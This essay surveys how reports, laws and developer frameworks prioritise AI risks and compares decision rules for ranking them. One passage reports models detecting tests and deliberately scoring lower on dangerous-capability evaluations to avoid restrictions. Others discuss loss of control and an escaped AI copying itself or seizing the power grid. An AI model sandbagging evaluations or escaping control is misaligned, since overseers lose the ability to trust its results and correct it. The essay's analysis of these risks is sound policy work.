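It may make little difference to an unemployed clerk with no political influence whether AI systems or a few hundred owners hold the power, but it matters more to anyone choosing a remedy. Competition law and limits on political donations could restrain human owners, but would do much less about AI systems that nobody controls. Bales also counts a permanent concentration of human power as an existential catastrophe, so this objection changes how the catastrophe would happen more than how much would be lost.

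### How good is the evidence for the links?

Most of the evidence is by analogy. Kulveit and colleagues point to states that live on oil revenue and are less responsive to their citizens. *Position* (2026), which proposes a tax on AI use, states that most citizens of countries such as Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That is wrong about Saudi Arabia and Oman, which are high-income countries. Saudi citizens have good public services but almost no say in how they are governed, so the comparison suggests a loss of political influence more than a loss of income. Norway was already a democracy when it became rich from oil, and it remained one. It still taxes wages heavily, so it isn't a full test, but it suggests that strong institutions can survive oil wealth if they exist before it arrives.

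Some claims about culture are also too confident. *Memetic Capture* (2026) calls culture the entry point through which AI's influence spreads to politics and then to the economy. According to the paper, this is "not a speculative future", because social media algorithms have already changed election results. The paper's source is a 2014 book chapter, which can't show what happened in the following decade. In the longest field experiment on hidden AI persuasion, eight weeks of it barely changed people's views.

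As with Carlsmith's estimate, each uncertain step makes a long argument less likely to hold. Kulveit and colleagues divide their argument into six claims. If each has an 80% chance of being true given the ones before it, the whole argument has a 26% chance of being true. At 50% each, the chance is 1.6%. Alternative routes to catastrophe raise the overall probability. Bales gives three, and if each independently had a 2% chance of happening, the chance of at least one happening would be almost 6%.

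More seriously, these papers mostly leave out AI's benefits. Bucknall and Dori-Hacohen accept that AI could help people deal with existential risks, but don't try to work out the net effect. Bales deliberately concentrates on what could go wrong, and notes that harms could also offset each other. For example, a dramatic AI accident might lead to rules that prevent worse ones. AI might also strengthen computer security more than it helps attackers. The papers therefore show how AI could raise existential risk indirectly, but not that it does so on balance. Bales acknowledges this and claims only that the danger is plausible enough to deserve more study.

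Researchers could test parts of the argument before any catastrophe. Kulveit and colleagues suggest measuring AI's share of GDP, its share of major corporate decisions, and how much popular culture people still create. A lasting fall in labour's share of income would be an early sign. Governments could then check whether their policies follow voters' wishes less closely where labour's share has fallen most.

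### When is a slow loss existential?

If "existential" covers every harm that might contribute to a catastrophe, it covers nearly everything. Someone could argue that potholes are an existential risk factor because they delay officials in an emergency. If potholes raised the yearly chance of extinction from 0.2% to 0.2001%, that would add about 370,000 expected deaths over 50 years among the people alive today. No study could detect such a small effect, so anyone could claim that almost any cause has one.

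The term is still useful if people apply it strictly. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026), permanent disempowerment requires that people lose meaningful influence over civilisation's direction and have no realistic way of ever getting it back. A decade of high unemployment would not meet the second condition, nor would a corrupt government that voters could remove. Such harms may be risk factors, but they belong high in a ranking of existential risks only if someone can give a reason to think they meaningfully raise the probability of existential catastrophe.

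Giving up control might also be good. The critical essay argues that well-aligned AI could make wiser and less selfish decisions than people do, and 80,000 Hours allows that a society run by benevolent AI could look like a utopia. Someone who values self-government for its own sake would still regret the loss. Others would care mainly about whether people lived well and could reverse the decision if the AI proved less benevolent than it seemed.

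### The same outcome can need different remedies

If the harms are linked, some people who put economic harm first and some who put extinction first fear the same outcome. They disagree about how it would happen, which affects what to do. Kasirzadeh recommends central controls for decisive risks, similar to those on nuclear weapons, with international monitoring of advanced AI and emergency plans. For accumulative risks, Kasirzadeh wants many regulators to watch different sectors and share their findings, as financial regulators do when they look for threats to the whole banking system.

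Tests before release would probably miss harms that build up through daily use. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) describes these harms as hard to assess because no single event clearly breaks a safety requirement. Chin concludes that much of the work on gradual loss of control has to happen after release, by managing how society adopts AI and making sure people's basic needs are met. But an income for displaced workers would not help stop a model that had escaped its developer's control.

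Some measures protect against more than one route to catastrophe. Screening orders for synthetic DNA makes it harder to build a biological weapon, and plans for restoring power after a cyberattack would help whether the attack came from criminals, a hostile state or an AI system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* calls such measures societal resilience and describes current efforts as "uneven and largely untested".

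Other measures reduce one risk but increase another. Putting all advanced AI under a single authority would make it easier to stop a dangerous project, but it would also concentrate power, which Bales thinks we should make a particular effort to prevent. A government could limit this risk by letting courts and independent inspectors oversee the authority, though they would need enough expertise to disagree with it.

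Krueger, one of Kulveit's co-authors, supports an international ban on more powerful AI, which would address both sudden takeover and gradual disempowerment. A ban would be much harder to agree on than unemployment payments or DNA screening, and it wouldn't stop companies from replacing workers with the models they already have.

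## Which risks do laws, developers and official assessments put first?

Most rules for AI developers focus on sudden disasters, such as an engineered pandemic or a cyberattack on a power grid. The two main scientific assessments of 2026 cover a much wider range of harms, including lost jobs and neglected languages, but neither identifies which harm should come first.

### Two assessments and no ranking

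The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, February 2026) sorts risks by how they arise. Malicious use covers crime, manipulation, cyberattacks and weapons. Malfunctions range from wrong answers to loss of control. Systemic risks come from many people and firms using AI at once. The report examines two of these, the effects on jobs and on human autonomy, meaning people's ability to make up their own minds and act accordingly.

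The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) followed in July. It groups its findings by area of life, with separate domains for the economy, information and democracy, and culture, alongside one for security. The panel has 40 members from every region, according to a United Nations press release (2026).

Agreement between the two reports is weaker evidence than agreement between separate groups would be, because Yoshua Bengio chairs the first report and co-chairs the UN panel, which cites the first report repeatedly. Bengio and colleagues dropped bias, privacy, copyright and environmental damage from this year's edition of the first report, partly to complement the UN panel's work. The panel leaves out military uses of AI because the General Assembly told it to. A harm's absence from either report therefore doesn't mean that the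 scientists thought it was small.

Bengio and colleagues judged that existing systems lacked the abilities needed to escape human control, partly because they lost track of long tasks. That reason is weaker now that AI systems can complete longer tasks, as METR's time horizons show. The United Nations panel stresses that nobody has a reliable method for keeping control of highly autonomous systems. Both findings can be true, because people could lack a way to control such systems even if no existing system is able to escape control.

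Both reports find that AI could affect a great many jobs but has not clearly reduced total employment. Bengio and colleagues cite an estimate that about 60% of jobs in advanced economies and 40% in emerging ones are exposed to AI. The UN panel cites forecasts that range from a productivity gain of less than 1% over ten years to full automation, in which output rises tenfold while wages fall sharply and workers' share of income drops from about 60% towards zero. The panel says the main unanswered question is who will get the gains. It also warns that most of the evidence comes from rich countries and may not apply in the countries where two-thirds of the world's workers live.

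The reports differ most on public knowledge and debate. Bengio and colleagues find that people use AI for manipulation outside the laboratory, but not yet widely. The UN panel goes further than its evidence supports when it lists the erosion of shared facts among the "foundational threats to democratic society". Part of that evidence is a count of 82 deepfakes of public figures in 38 countries over one year, which is small for such a claim even if researchers missed many. The panel itself says that scientists poorly understand how individual conversations with AI add up to effects on a whole society.

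The February report has no category for culture. Its closest finding is that a group of clinicians became 6% worse at detecting tumours without AI support three months after they began using it. The UN panel says much more about culture, mainly about people whom AI serves badly. Developers train their models well in only a small fraction of the world's 7,000 languages, although more than 1,000 others have enough speakers and data to be included. In Tigrinya, which 7 to 9 million people speak in Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, machine translation has turned "intravenous antibiotics" into "intravenous insecticides".

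Neither report ranks these risks. Bengio and colleagues call setting priorities a key challenge for policymakers and leave it to them. The UN panel describes its work as "policy-relevant but not policy-prescriptive". This restraint is reasonable, because no experiment can show how many lost jobs are as bad as a lost language. But the scientists could have given a range for the probability and size of each risk, and let governments decide how much each harm matters.

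### What does European law cover?

The European Union's AI Act is binding, and companies can follow its voluntary code of practice for general-purpose AI to comply with part of it. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the Act's rules for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025. The European Commission was due to start enforcing them a year later, with the power to demand information or recall a model. More than two dozen companies had signed the code by December 2025, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI.

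Signatories must always assess the code's four listed risks (weapons of mass destruction, loss of control, cyber offence and manipulation). CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, explains that they must also look for others. The Dutch organisation ALLAI (2025) notes that these can include threats to fundamental rights, the well-being of society and democratic processes. A developer could therefore have to deal with a threat to public debate, or even employment, but only if it decides that its model poses one.

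The word "systemic" causes some confusion because EU law applies it to large-scale harm from the most capable models, while Bengio and colleagues apply it to the effects of widespread AI use. Mass unemployment is a systemic risk in their report, but it isn't one of the four that the code specifies.

The code's deadlines for reporting serious incidents also favour sudden harms. A signatory has two days to report that its model was involved in a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, five days for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious harm to someone's health, to property, to the environment or to fundamental rights. The deadline is shorter for a blackout than for a death, presumably because a fast response can still limit the damage. All these deadlines start when the company learns that its model was involved in a particular event. Gradual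 harms, such as a profession ceasing to train beginners or parents ceasing to speak a language to their children, can't be traced to a particular day.

The European Commission lists three chapters in the code, on transparency, copyright, and safety and security. The copyright chapter may protect some cultural work, because copyright rules can help writers and artists earn a living. However, the code doesn't treat the loss of their livelihoods as a systemic risk.

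### How many deaths make a catastrophe?

California's SB 53, which Governor Newsom signed in September 2025, requires the largest developers to publish how they assess and reduce catastrophic risks. The law sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The model must also have contributed in one of three ways:

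- It gave expert-level help with a biological, chemical, radiological or nuclear weapon.
- It carried out a cyberattack, or something that would be a serious crime if a person did it, without meaningful human oversight.
- It escaped the control of its developer or user.

New York's RAISE Act, as the legislature passed it in June 2025, set the threshold at 100 people killed or seriously injured, or $1 billion in damage. It covered harm from weapons and from crimes that AI commits without meaningful human intervention. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after legislators agreed to bring it closer to California's law.

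These thresholds are lower than the Delphi study's, where a catastrophe began at a million deaths. They also imply a much higher dollar value per victim. California's figures equate one person killed or seriously injured with about $20 million. New York's original figures used $10 million, the same as the value of a statistical life that American agencies use.

Both laws cover only certain kinds of event, and size matters only within those kinds, so a slow harm can be far larger and still not count. At the illustrative loss of $150,000 per displaced worker, about 6,700 layoffs would cost $1 billion. Neither law would apply if a bank replaced that many people with AI, or even if 14 million people were laid off, because layoffs are neither a weapon nor a crime. The death of a language would not count either, however many people had spoken it.

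Most US state AI bills address slower harms, but they mostly regulate particular products and uses. SB 53 and the RAISE Act apply instead to the developers of the most powerful models, whatever people later use the models for.

### What do developers promise to test for?

Developers' safety frameworks describe what a company will do as its models become more capable. Most rely on "if-then" commitments. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice meaningful help in making a biological weapon, the developer tightens its security, restricts access and monitors use more closely. Meta and OpenAI both said they would stop development at the highest risk level, though OpenAI would do so only until it had adequate safeguards.

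Twelve companies published or updated such a framework in 2025. The table shows how many named each kind of risk, based on the list that Bengio and colleagues compiled late that year.

| Risk | Frameworks, out of 12 |
|---|---|
| Biological, chemical or similar weapons | 11 |
| Cyberattacks or malware | 11 |
| AI that escapes control, acts autonomously or does AI research | 9 |
| Persuasion or manipulation | 3 |
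| Unlawful discrimination | 2 |
| Job loss | 0 |
| Loss of languages or cultural variety | 0 |

The three best-known developers have treated persuasion differently in their safety frameworks. OpenAI's first framework, from December 2023, made it one of four tracked risks. The April 2025 version dropped it and left the problem to other policies, such as limits on using the models for political campaigns. Google DeepMind's first framework, from 2024, had no threshold for manipulation, but the third version added one in September 2025. Anthropic acknowledged the danger of highly persuasive models in 2024 but thought researchers didn't yet understand it well enough for a commitment. Its framework at the end of 2025 still had no threshold for persuasion.

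All three companies had access to much the same research, so the evidence alone doesn't explain their choices. OpenAI's framework tracks a risk only if it is plausible, measurable, severe, substantially new, and either sudden or impossible to remedy. It defines severe harm as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. Mass unemployment could easily be severe enough, but it would be hard to measure before release, it would develop over years, and governments could compensate many of the people it hurt. Given these criteria, OpenAI left job loss off the list deliberately.

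The United Nations panel points out that developers define their own thresholds, with no standard tests or outside verification. A company can therefore remove a risk from its framework without showing that the danger has fallen.

### Does testability explain the pattern?

Developers can test a model's knowledge of weapons before release, but not its effect on employment. Bengio and colleagues say it is often hard to predict even whether a system will replace workers, help them or create new work.

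An if-then commitment would also be hard to write for job losses. A developer that found its model could do most of an accountant's work would probably advertise it. Developers can usually make a model refuse to help with a nerve agent without losing many customers, but they can't remove the threat to accountants this way, because customers pay for the ability that creates it.

Which risks come first depends on how easily blame can be assigned, as well as on testing. If someone makes a weapon with a model's help, investigators may be able to read the conversation and identify the company. But a court would struggle to decide how much responsibility one developer bears for young accountants being unable to find work, because the cause may be thousands of hiring decisions, several companies' models and a rise in interest rates.

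But testability explains only part of the pattern. Researchers can measure flattery and made-up answers before release, yet neither is a main risk in most frameworks. They can also test whether using AI weakens people's skills. The UN panel describes a randomised trial with nearly a thousand secondary school students in Türkiye. An ordinary chatbot improved their results in maths practice by 48%, and a version that gave step-by-step hints improved them by 127%. When the students later worked without AI, those who had used the ordinary chatbot did worse than those who had never had one. The hints largely prevented this. A developer of educational software could run a similar trial before release.

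Loss of control appears in many frameworks, although the tests for it are poor and may be getting less reliable as models increasingly detect when they are being tested. In some experiments, models scored lower on tests of dangerous abilities after being told that a high score would lead to restrictions. A good result might therefore mean that a model is safe or that it detected the test.

So developers include some risks that they can't test well, such as help with nerve agents, and leave out some that they can, such as flattery. Severity explains much of the difference, since a nerve agent could kill thousands of people at once and flattery is very unlikely to. Commercial interest may explain some of it too, because many users like flattery and could be put off by limits on it, while refusing to help with nerve agents affects very few users.

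### Sensible specialisation or a gap?

Governments have good reason to leave slow harms to agencies other than AI safety regulators. Car safety regulators crash-test cars before they go on sale, but leave traffic jams and empty high streets to transport and planning departments. A labour ministry knows far more about unemployment than an AI safety office, and it doesn't need to prove that AI caused a layoff, because it can pay the same benefit to someone who lost their job in a recession. Schools can decide when pupils should work without AI, and competition authorities already know how to investigate mergers.

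This division works only where another body has the job and does it. Often no body is in charge of countering disinformation. The UN panel cites an assessment of 23 countries by the OECD, a group of mostly rich democracies. The assessment found that few of them had a national strategy against disinformation. In a survey of European schools, only about half either had rules on AI or banned it. Fewer than a third of developing countries have a national AI strategy. It is also hard to name a ministry responsible for making sure programmers keep answering each other's questions in public.

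Some slow harms depend on decisions that only developers can make. A media regulator can warn people about flattering chatbots, and Ethiopia's health ministry can tell hospitals not to rely on a bad Tigrinya translation, but the regulator can't retrain the chatbots and the ministry can't correct a foreign company's model. Responsibility for these harms has gone to people who can't fix the cause. Job loss is different, because a government can do a lot about it without changing the model.

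Even a capable ministry may lack information. The UN panel says that countries will struggle to measure AI's effects on jobs, wages and inequality unless developers give national statistical offices more privacy-protecting access to data. Companies can produce such data when they choose to. OpenAI estimated that about 0.15% of ChatGPT's weekly users, or roughly a million of 700 million people, showed signs of heightened emotional attachment to it. A pre-release test would probably have missed this, because attachment forms over many conversations.

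Legislators could therefore close part of the gap without asking developers to predict unemployment. They could require the largest companies to report every year which occupations use their models to do whole tasks, how often the models flatter users, and how well the models work in smaller languages. Labour ministries, education departments and researchers would then decide what to do about the results. The reports would be imperfect because developers don't always know what their customers do with a model, and companies would have a reason to choose measures that make them look good. A regulator could limit this selective reporting by setting the measures itself and letting outsiders check a sample of the data.

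## Which ranking rule holds up when the probabilities are uncertain?

Better data would help governments estimate the risks, but they would still need a rule for turning those estimates into a ranking. Six rules come up often.

### Six rules

The most familiar rule ranks risks by expected loss, highest first. This fits how risk managers define risk, as Sætra and Danaher (2023) explain in *Resolving the battle of short- vs. long-term AI risks*.

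In the 1940s, the statistician Abraham Wald proposed a rule, known as maximin, that needs no probabilities. It picks the option whose worst possible outcome is least bad. For a list of risks, the rule ranks the one that could do the most damage first, however unlikely it is.

Safety regulators often set limits on tolerable risk instead. In *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001), Britain's Health and Safety Executive treats a yearly chance of death above 1 in 10,000 as intolerable for the public and a chance below 1 in a million as broadly acceptable. Economists can also calculate a limit. *The Economics of p(doom)* (2025) finds that a planner acting for everyone would accept a one-off extinction risk in return for the wealth AI would bring only if the risk was below 0.28%. If the risk continued and grew as people got richer, the planner would never accept it.

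A fourth rule favours whatever prevents the most harm per unit of effort. 80,000 Hours' *A framework for comparing global problems in terms of expected impact* breaks this into scale, solvability (another word for tractability) and neglectedness, defined so that they multiply to the good done per extra dollar:

$$\frac{\text{good done}}{\text{share solved}} \times \frac{\text{share solved}}{\text{\% rise in resources}} \times \frac{\text{\% rise in resources}}{\text{extra dollar}}$$

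The economists Kenneth Arrow and Anthony Fisher argued in 1974 that keeping a choice open has value in itself, which is a reason to take special care over irreversible harms. If a government floods a valley to build a dam and later learns that the valley was valuable, it can't undo the damage, but if it waits, it can still build the dam later.

The last rule gives priority to people who are badly off. Derek Parfit argued that a benefit matters more the worse off its recipient is. Some funders do something similar with money. Oehlsen (2024) explains in *Philanthropic Cause Prioritization* that Open Philanthropy valued an extra dollar for someone on $500 a year as much as $100 for someone on $50,000, because a dollar helps a poor person more. Parfit would go further and give the poor person extra weight even if both gained the same amount of well-being.

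### Three invented risks

The numbers in this table are only an illustration, and the points of harm stand in for the common unit that nobody has found.

| | AI kills everyone | Mass unemployment | Loss of small languages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance over ten years | 0.2% | 30% | 90% |
| Harm if it happens (points) | 4,000 | 40 | 2 |
| Expected harm (points) | 8 | 12 | 1.8 |
| Reversible? | No | Mostly | No |
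| Who suffers | Everyone | Office workers | Some of the world's poorest people |
| Yearly spending on prevention | $2 billion | $100 billion | $100 million |
| Expected harm removed by doubling that spending | 10% | 10% | 30% |

Each of the three risks ranks first under at least one rule. The last column shows how likely extinction would have to be to rank first, if nothing else changed.

| Rule | Risk that comes first | Extinction comes first above |
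|---|---|---|
| Highest expected loss | Unemployment | 0.3% |
| Avoid the worst case | Extinction | 0% |
| Limits on tolerable risk | Extinction | 0.1% |
| Most harm prevented per dollar | Languages | 2.7% |
| Irreversible harms first | Extinction | 0.045% |
| Priority to the worst off | Languages | 0.24% |

Three of these results need some explanation:

- **Tolerable risk.** A 0.2% chance over ten years is about 1 in 5,000 a year, twice the British limit. That limit covers only deaths, so it can't rank unemployment against languages. The economic limit of 0.28% would allow the same extinction risk.
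- **Harm prevented per dollar.** An extra $100 million would double spending on languages and prevent 0.54 points of harm. It would raise spending on extinction by only 5% and prevent about 0.04 points. For unemployment, the figure is about 0.001.
- **The worst off.** Suppose harm to the poorest tenth of humanity counts ten times. Language loss, which falls entirely on them, rises from 1.8 points to 18. Extinction rises from 8 to 15.2, because a tenth of its victims are in that group. Unemployment stays at 12.

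Actual estimates of extinction risk range from the superforecasters' 0.05% per decade to Hubinger's figure of over 10%. Nearly all of these thresholds fall within that range, and under four of the six rules the result depends on which estimate is used.

The other two rules, avoiding the worst case and putting irreversible harms first, rank extinction first throughout, but both have serious faults. Avoiding the worst case is stable only because it ignores probability, so governments following it would also have to prepare for Thorstad's eternity of Christmas carols. Putting irreversible harms first ranks the loss of small languages above unemployment here, although the expected harm from unemployment is almost seven times as large.

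The ranking by harm prevented per dollar stays the same until the chance of extinction reaches 2.7%, but it is very sensitive to solvability. If doubling the language budget removed 2% of the harm instead of 30%, extinction would rank first. *Most problems fall within a 100x tractability range (under certain assumptions)* argues that solvability varies much less between problems than scale or neglectedness does, but a hundredfold range is still more than enough to reverse this ranking.

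How the problems are defined also affects the result. 80,000 Hours warns that narrow problems tend to look better than broad ones. "Small languages" is much narrower than "mass unemployment", so it would be fairer to compare language recording with the best single jobs programme, such as paid apprenticeships. *Against neglectedness* argues that the framework gives neglectedness too much weight. 80,000 Hours accepts that neglect is a good sign only if other people are ignoring the problem for bad reasons. They may instead be ignoring it because money wouldn't help.

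Harm prevented per dollar is still the best of the six rules for dividing a budget, because it is the only one that depends on what the money would achieve. A limit on tolerable risk is better for deciding whether a company may release a dangerous model, because a regulator can refuse permission without first working out whether the same effort would do more good elsewhere, such as in saving languages.

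### Should one risk get everything?

If every extra dollar does as much good as the last, the whole budget should go to the risk where a dollar prevents the most harm. Suppose $1 million prevents 6 points of harm from one risk, 3 from another and 1 from a third. Spending $100 million on the first prevents 600 points, while dividing it equally among the three prevents about 333.

Usually, though, the first dollars do more than later ones. A common assumption is that returns are logarithmic, so each doubling of spending does the same amount of good. The best division then maximises

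$$\sum_i w_i \ln s_i$$

where $s_i$ is the share of the budget that goes to risk $i$, and the weight $w_i$ reflects how much good a given percentage rise in spending on it would do. A little more money for risk $i$ is worth $w_i/s_i$. If this value were higher for one risk than for another, moving money towards it would help, so at the best division the values must be equal. The shares are therefore proportional to the weights:

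$$s_i = \frac{w_i}{\sum_j w_j}$$

Weights of 6, 3 and 1 give shares of 60%, 30% and 10%. At those shares, a little more money is equally valuable for each risk, since 6/0.6, 3/0.3 and 1/0.1 all equal 10.

The researcher Owen Cotton-Barratt explains why returns might be roughly logarithmic. He considers a field with many separate problems, some a thousand times harder than others but no more valuable to solve. Researchers solve the easy ones first, and each doubling of effort then produces roughly the same benefit. Drug research seems to fit this pattern. Cotton-Barratt notes that American regulators have approved new drugs at a fairly steady rate even though research spending has grown exponentially.

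The same formula applies if causes multiply each other's value. *When causes multiply* gives the example of a world with wonderful art where everyone starves, and a rich world with no culture worth having. Neither is attractive, so it makes sense to spend on both causes. But a commenter points out that such effects are often small. Cutting existential risk from 10% to 9% would be an enormous achievement, but it would make saving a life from malaria only about 1% more valuable, because civilisation would be slightly more likely to survive.

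Logarithmic returns can't hold at every level of spending. The logarithm of zero is minus infinity, so under the formula a government would have to spend something on every risk, however trivial. The formula also fails when spending is high. In the invented example, it would divide the total of about $102 billion into 31% for extinction, 47% for unemployment and 21% for languages. The language budget would rise from $100 million to about $22 billion, which on these assumptions would remove more than twice as much harm as there is.

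Cotton-Barratt also excludes fields where one solution is worth far more than all the others. Controlling superintelligence could be such a field if it depends on a single method that either works or doesn't. Half the money might then achieve almost nothing, so dividing the budget could be a mistake.

Even where the formula works, the shares apply to everyone's combined spending. Suppose the risks with weights of 6, 3 and 1 already receive $150 million, $40 million and $10 million. The third has the smallest weight, but it also has the least funding relative to its weight, so a donor with $3 million should give all of it to that risk. Society can still spread its money sensibly if each small donor supports only one cause.

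### What if nobody agrees on the probabilities?

Deep uncertainty exists when people don't know, or can't agree on, how a system works, how likely its outcomes are, or how to value them. AI fits this description well. One response is to average the probability estimates, but people who disagree about the risk may also disagree about how much weight each estimate deserves.

Another response is to choose measures that work reasonably well whichever estimate is right. The next table, which also uses invented figures, compares three programmes that cost the same. Unemployment again has an expected harm of 12 points, and extinction would do 4,000 points of harm.

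| Programme | Harm prevented if the chance of extinction is 0.05% | Harm prevented if it is 10% |
|---|---|---|
| AI control research, which removes 10% of the extinction risk | 0.2 | 40 |
| Jobs programme, which removes 10% of the harm from unemployment | 1.2 | 1.2 |
| Shared measure, which removes 6% of both | 0.84 | 24.7 |

The shared measure is never the best choice, but it always prevents at least 60% as much harm as the best one. That figure could be as low as 17% for the control research and 3% for the jobs programme. A government that can't choose between the estimates therefore has a reason to prefer the shared measure.

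That reason is weaker when we count points of harm instead of percentages. The shared measure prevents about 15 points less than the control research if the high estimate is right, while the control research prevents only 1 point less than the jobs programme if the low estimate is right. Anyone who thinks the high estimate has more than about a 4% chance of being right should expect the control research to do more good. Shared measures are most attractive to people who won't put even a rough number on that chance, or who need to persuade others who would give it a very different number.

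Open Philanthropy has used another rule for choosing between worldviews. A funder should pay for a project if one plausible worldview implies that it would do an unusually large amount of good, and another implies that funding it would give up only a modest amount of good. In the first invented example, moving $100 million from unemployment to languages would take a thousandth of the unemployment budget and double the languages budget. People who think unemployment matters more could accept that fairly easily.

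### The case for resilience

The leading current argument for measures that cover many risks comes from Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, which announced a new research organisation. They expect AI to transform society, but no faster than people and organisations can change. They want a broad set of defences that includes alignment but centres on societal resilience, which they call "the most neglected component today".

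They also expect very capable models to remain widely available. If so, making one company's model safe won't stop a criminal from using another, and society needs defences that work regardless of which model the criminal has. For example, a hospital that can treat patients for a week without its computers is safer whatever caused the computers to fail. *Load-Bearing* (Pendleton, Levite and Kolasky, 2026) makes a related case for American infrastructure, where it finds that companies are adopting AI faster than they can protect against its risks.

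Resilience may not stay neglected for long. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to it. But a $25 billion commitment that OpenAI announced in October 2025 also covered medical research. Committed money also has yet to be spent, and spending heavily on one kind of resilience, such as computer security, would leave others as neglected as before.

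The main objection is that general resilience does little against a decisive loss of control. A hospital's generator is useful in a blackout because engineers are repairing the grid. If AI systems had taken over the grid and could defeat anyone who tried to take it back, the generator would eventually run out of fuel. Suppose the shared measure in the last table still removed 6% of the harm from unemployment but only 0.5% of the extinction risk. At a 10% chance of extinction, it would prevent 2.7 points of harm, compared with 40 for the control research.

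Kapoor and colleagues reject the idea that superintelligence would overcome every obstacle. They note that some of the AI industry's strongest critics share this idea with its chief executives, and so focus on slowing AI down. As evidence that AI is still limited, they cite a test in which expert reviewers clearly rejected research papers written by leading AI agents. The test is fair evidence about current systems, but weak evidence about what more capable ones could do in five years. In *AI is Not Normal Technology*, a reply to an earlier essay by Narayanan and Kapoor, oliviahelens insists that progress on alignment and governance is urgent.

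Resilience could still make a takeover harder in its early stages. Secure computers give an escaped system fewer places to copy itself, and the delay gives people more time to notice. How much resilience helps against loss of control depends on how suddenly AI could gain an overwhelming advantage, and the two sides disagree about that too. Since Kapoor and colleagues still want some work on alignment, much of the dispute is about how to divide effort between alignment and resilience. If additional work on each has diminishing returns, both deserve some effort.

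### Can people agree without ranking the risks?

In *Bridging the Gap*, Stix and Maas (2021) propose that people worried about present harms and people worried about extinction stop trying to settle which matters more. They borrow from constitutional law the idea of an incompletely theorised agreement, in which people agree on what to do without agreeing on why, as governments did when they adopted the Universal Declaration of Human Rights. They think such an agreement is appropriate when a problem is urgent and the underlying disagreement is unlikely to end soon.

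They suggest four areas for such agreements: norms for publishing research that others could misuse, rules on military AI, protecting public debate from disinformation, and protecting citizens from manipulation and surveillance. One person might support action against disinformation to protect the next election, and another because they think a misinformed public would handle superintelligence badly. Lawfare similarly argues that many of the regulatory steps needed to deal with present harms would also be first steps towards controlling more advanced systems.

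Two historical cases give some reason to think cooperation helps. In 1975, biologists worried about genetic engineering met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards, while nanotechnology researchers quarrelled in public in the early 2000s and may have lost influence over policy. But Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their argument, and a few examples can't show that cooperation caused the different outcomes.

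They acknowledge that such agreements can fall apart when the technology changes, because nobody has worked out how far the agreements extend, and can end a debate that might have produced a better policy. The worst result would be a vague promise of "responsible AI" that everyone can sign and nobody has to act on. An agreement that outside auditors must test every large model for three named dangers would be much more useful, but people would have to choose the three.

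Sætra and Danaher propose that both sides use the tools of ordinary risk management. They compare AI to a chemical company that faces spills today and a long-term threat to its whole business. Sensible managers would work on both, in proportion to each risk. They could tolerate a risk, reduce it, transfer it to someone else or stop the activity that causes it. This approach gives both sides a shared vocabulary, but they still have to rank the risks by placing each one on a grid of likelihood and impact.

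Some critics would refuse to take part. The linguist Emily Bender has said that people who warn about extinction are "not natural allies" of those who work on present harms. Others regard any supposedly objective measurement of risk as political, because choosing which risks to measure favours some people's concerns. Sætra and Danaher doubt that a shared grid would persuade these critics, though limited agreement on something like audits might still be possible.

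People can often avoid ranking risks when one measure serves several purposes, or when separate bodies, such as a labour ministry and a security institute, have their own money and staff. But the finance ministry that funds both still has to decide, at least roughly, whose work matters more. Ranking is also unavoidable when two projects need the same scarce experts, when a legislature has time for only one bill, or when a measure against one risk makes another worse. If officials refuse to choose in those cases, the outcome will probably depend on last year's budget or the best-funded lobbyists.

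Even then, they seldom need a complete ranking of AI's dangers. An institute that can hire ten more people might have to choose between testing whether models help users make bioweapons and testing whether they flatter users. It needs to estimate how much harm ten people could prevent in each job, which is much easier to argue about than whether survival matters more than truth.
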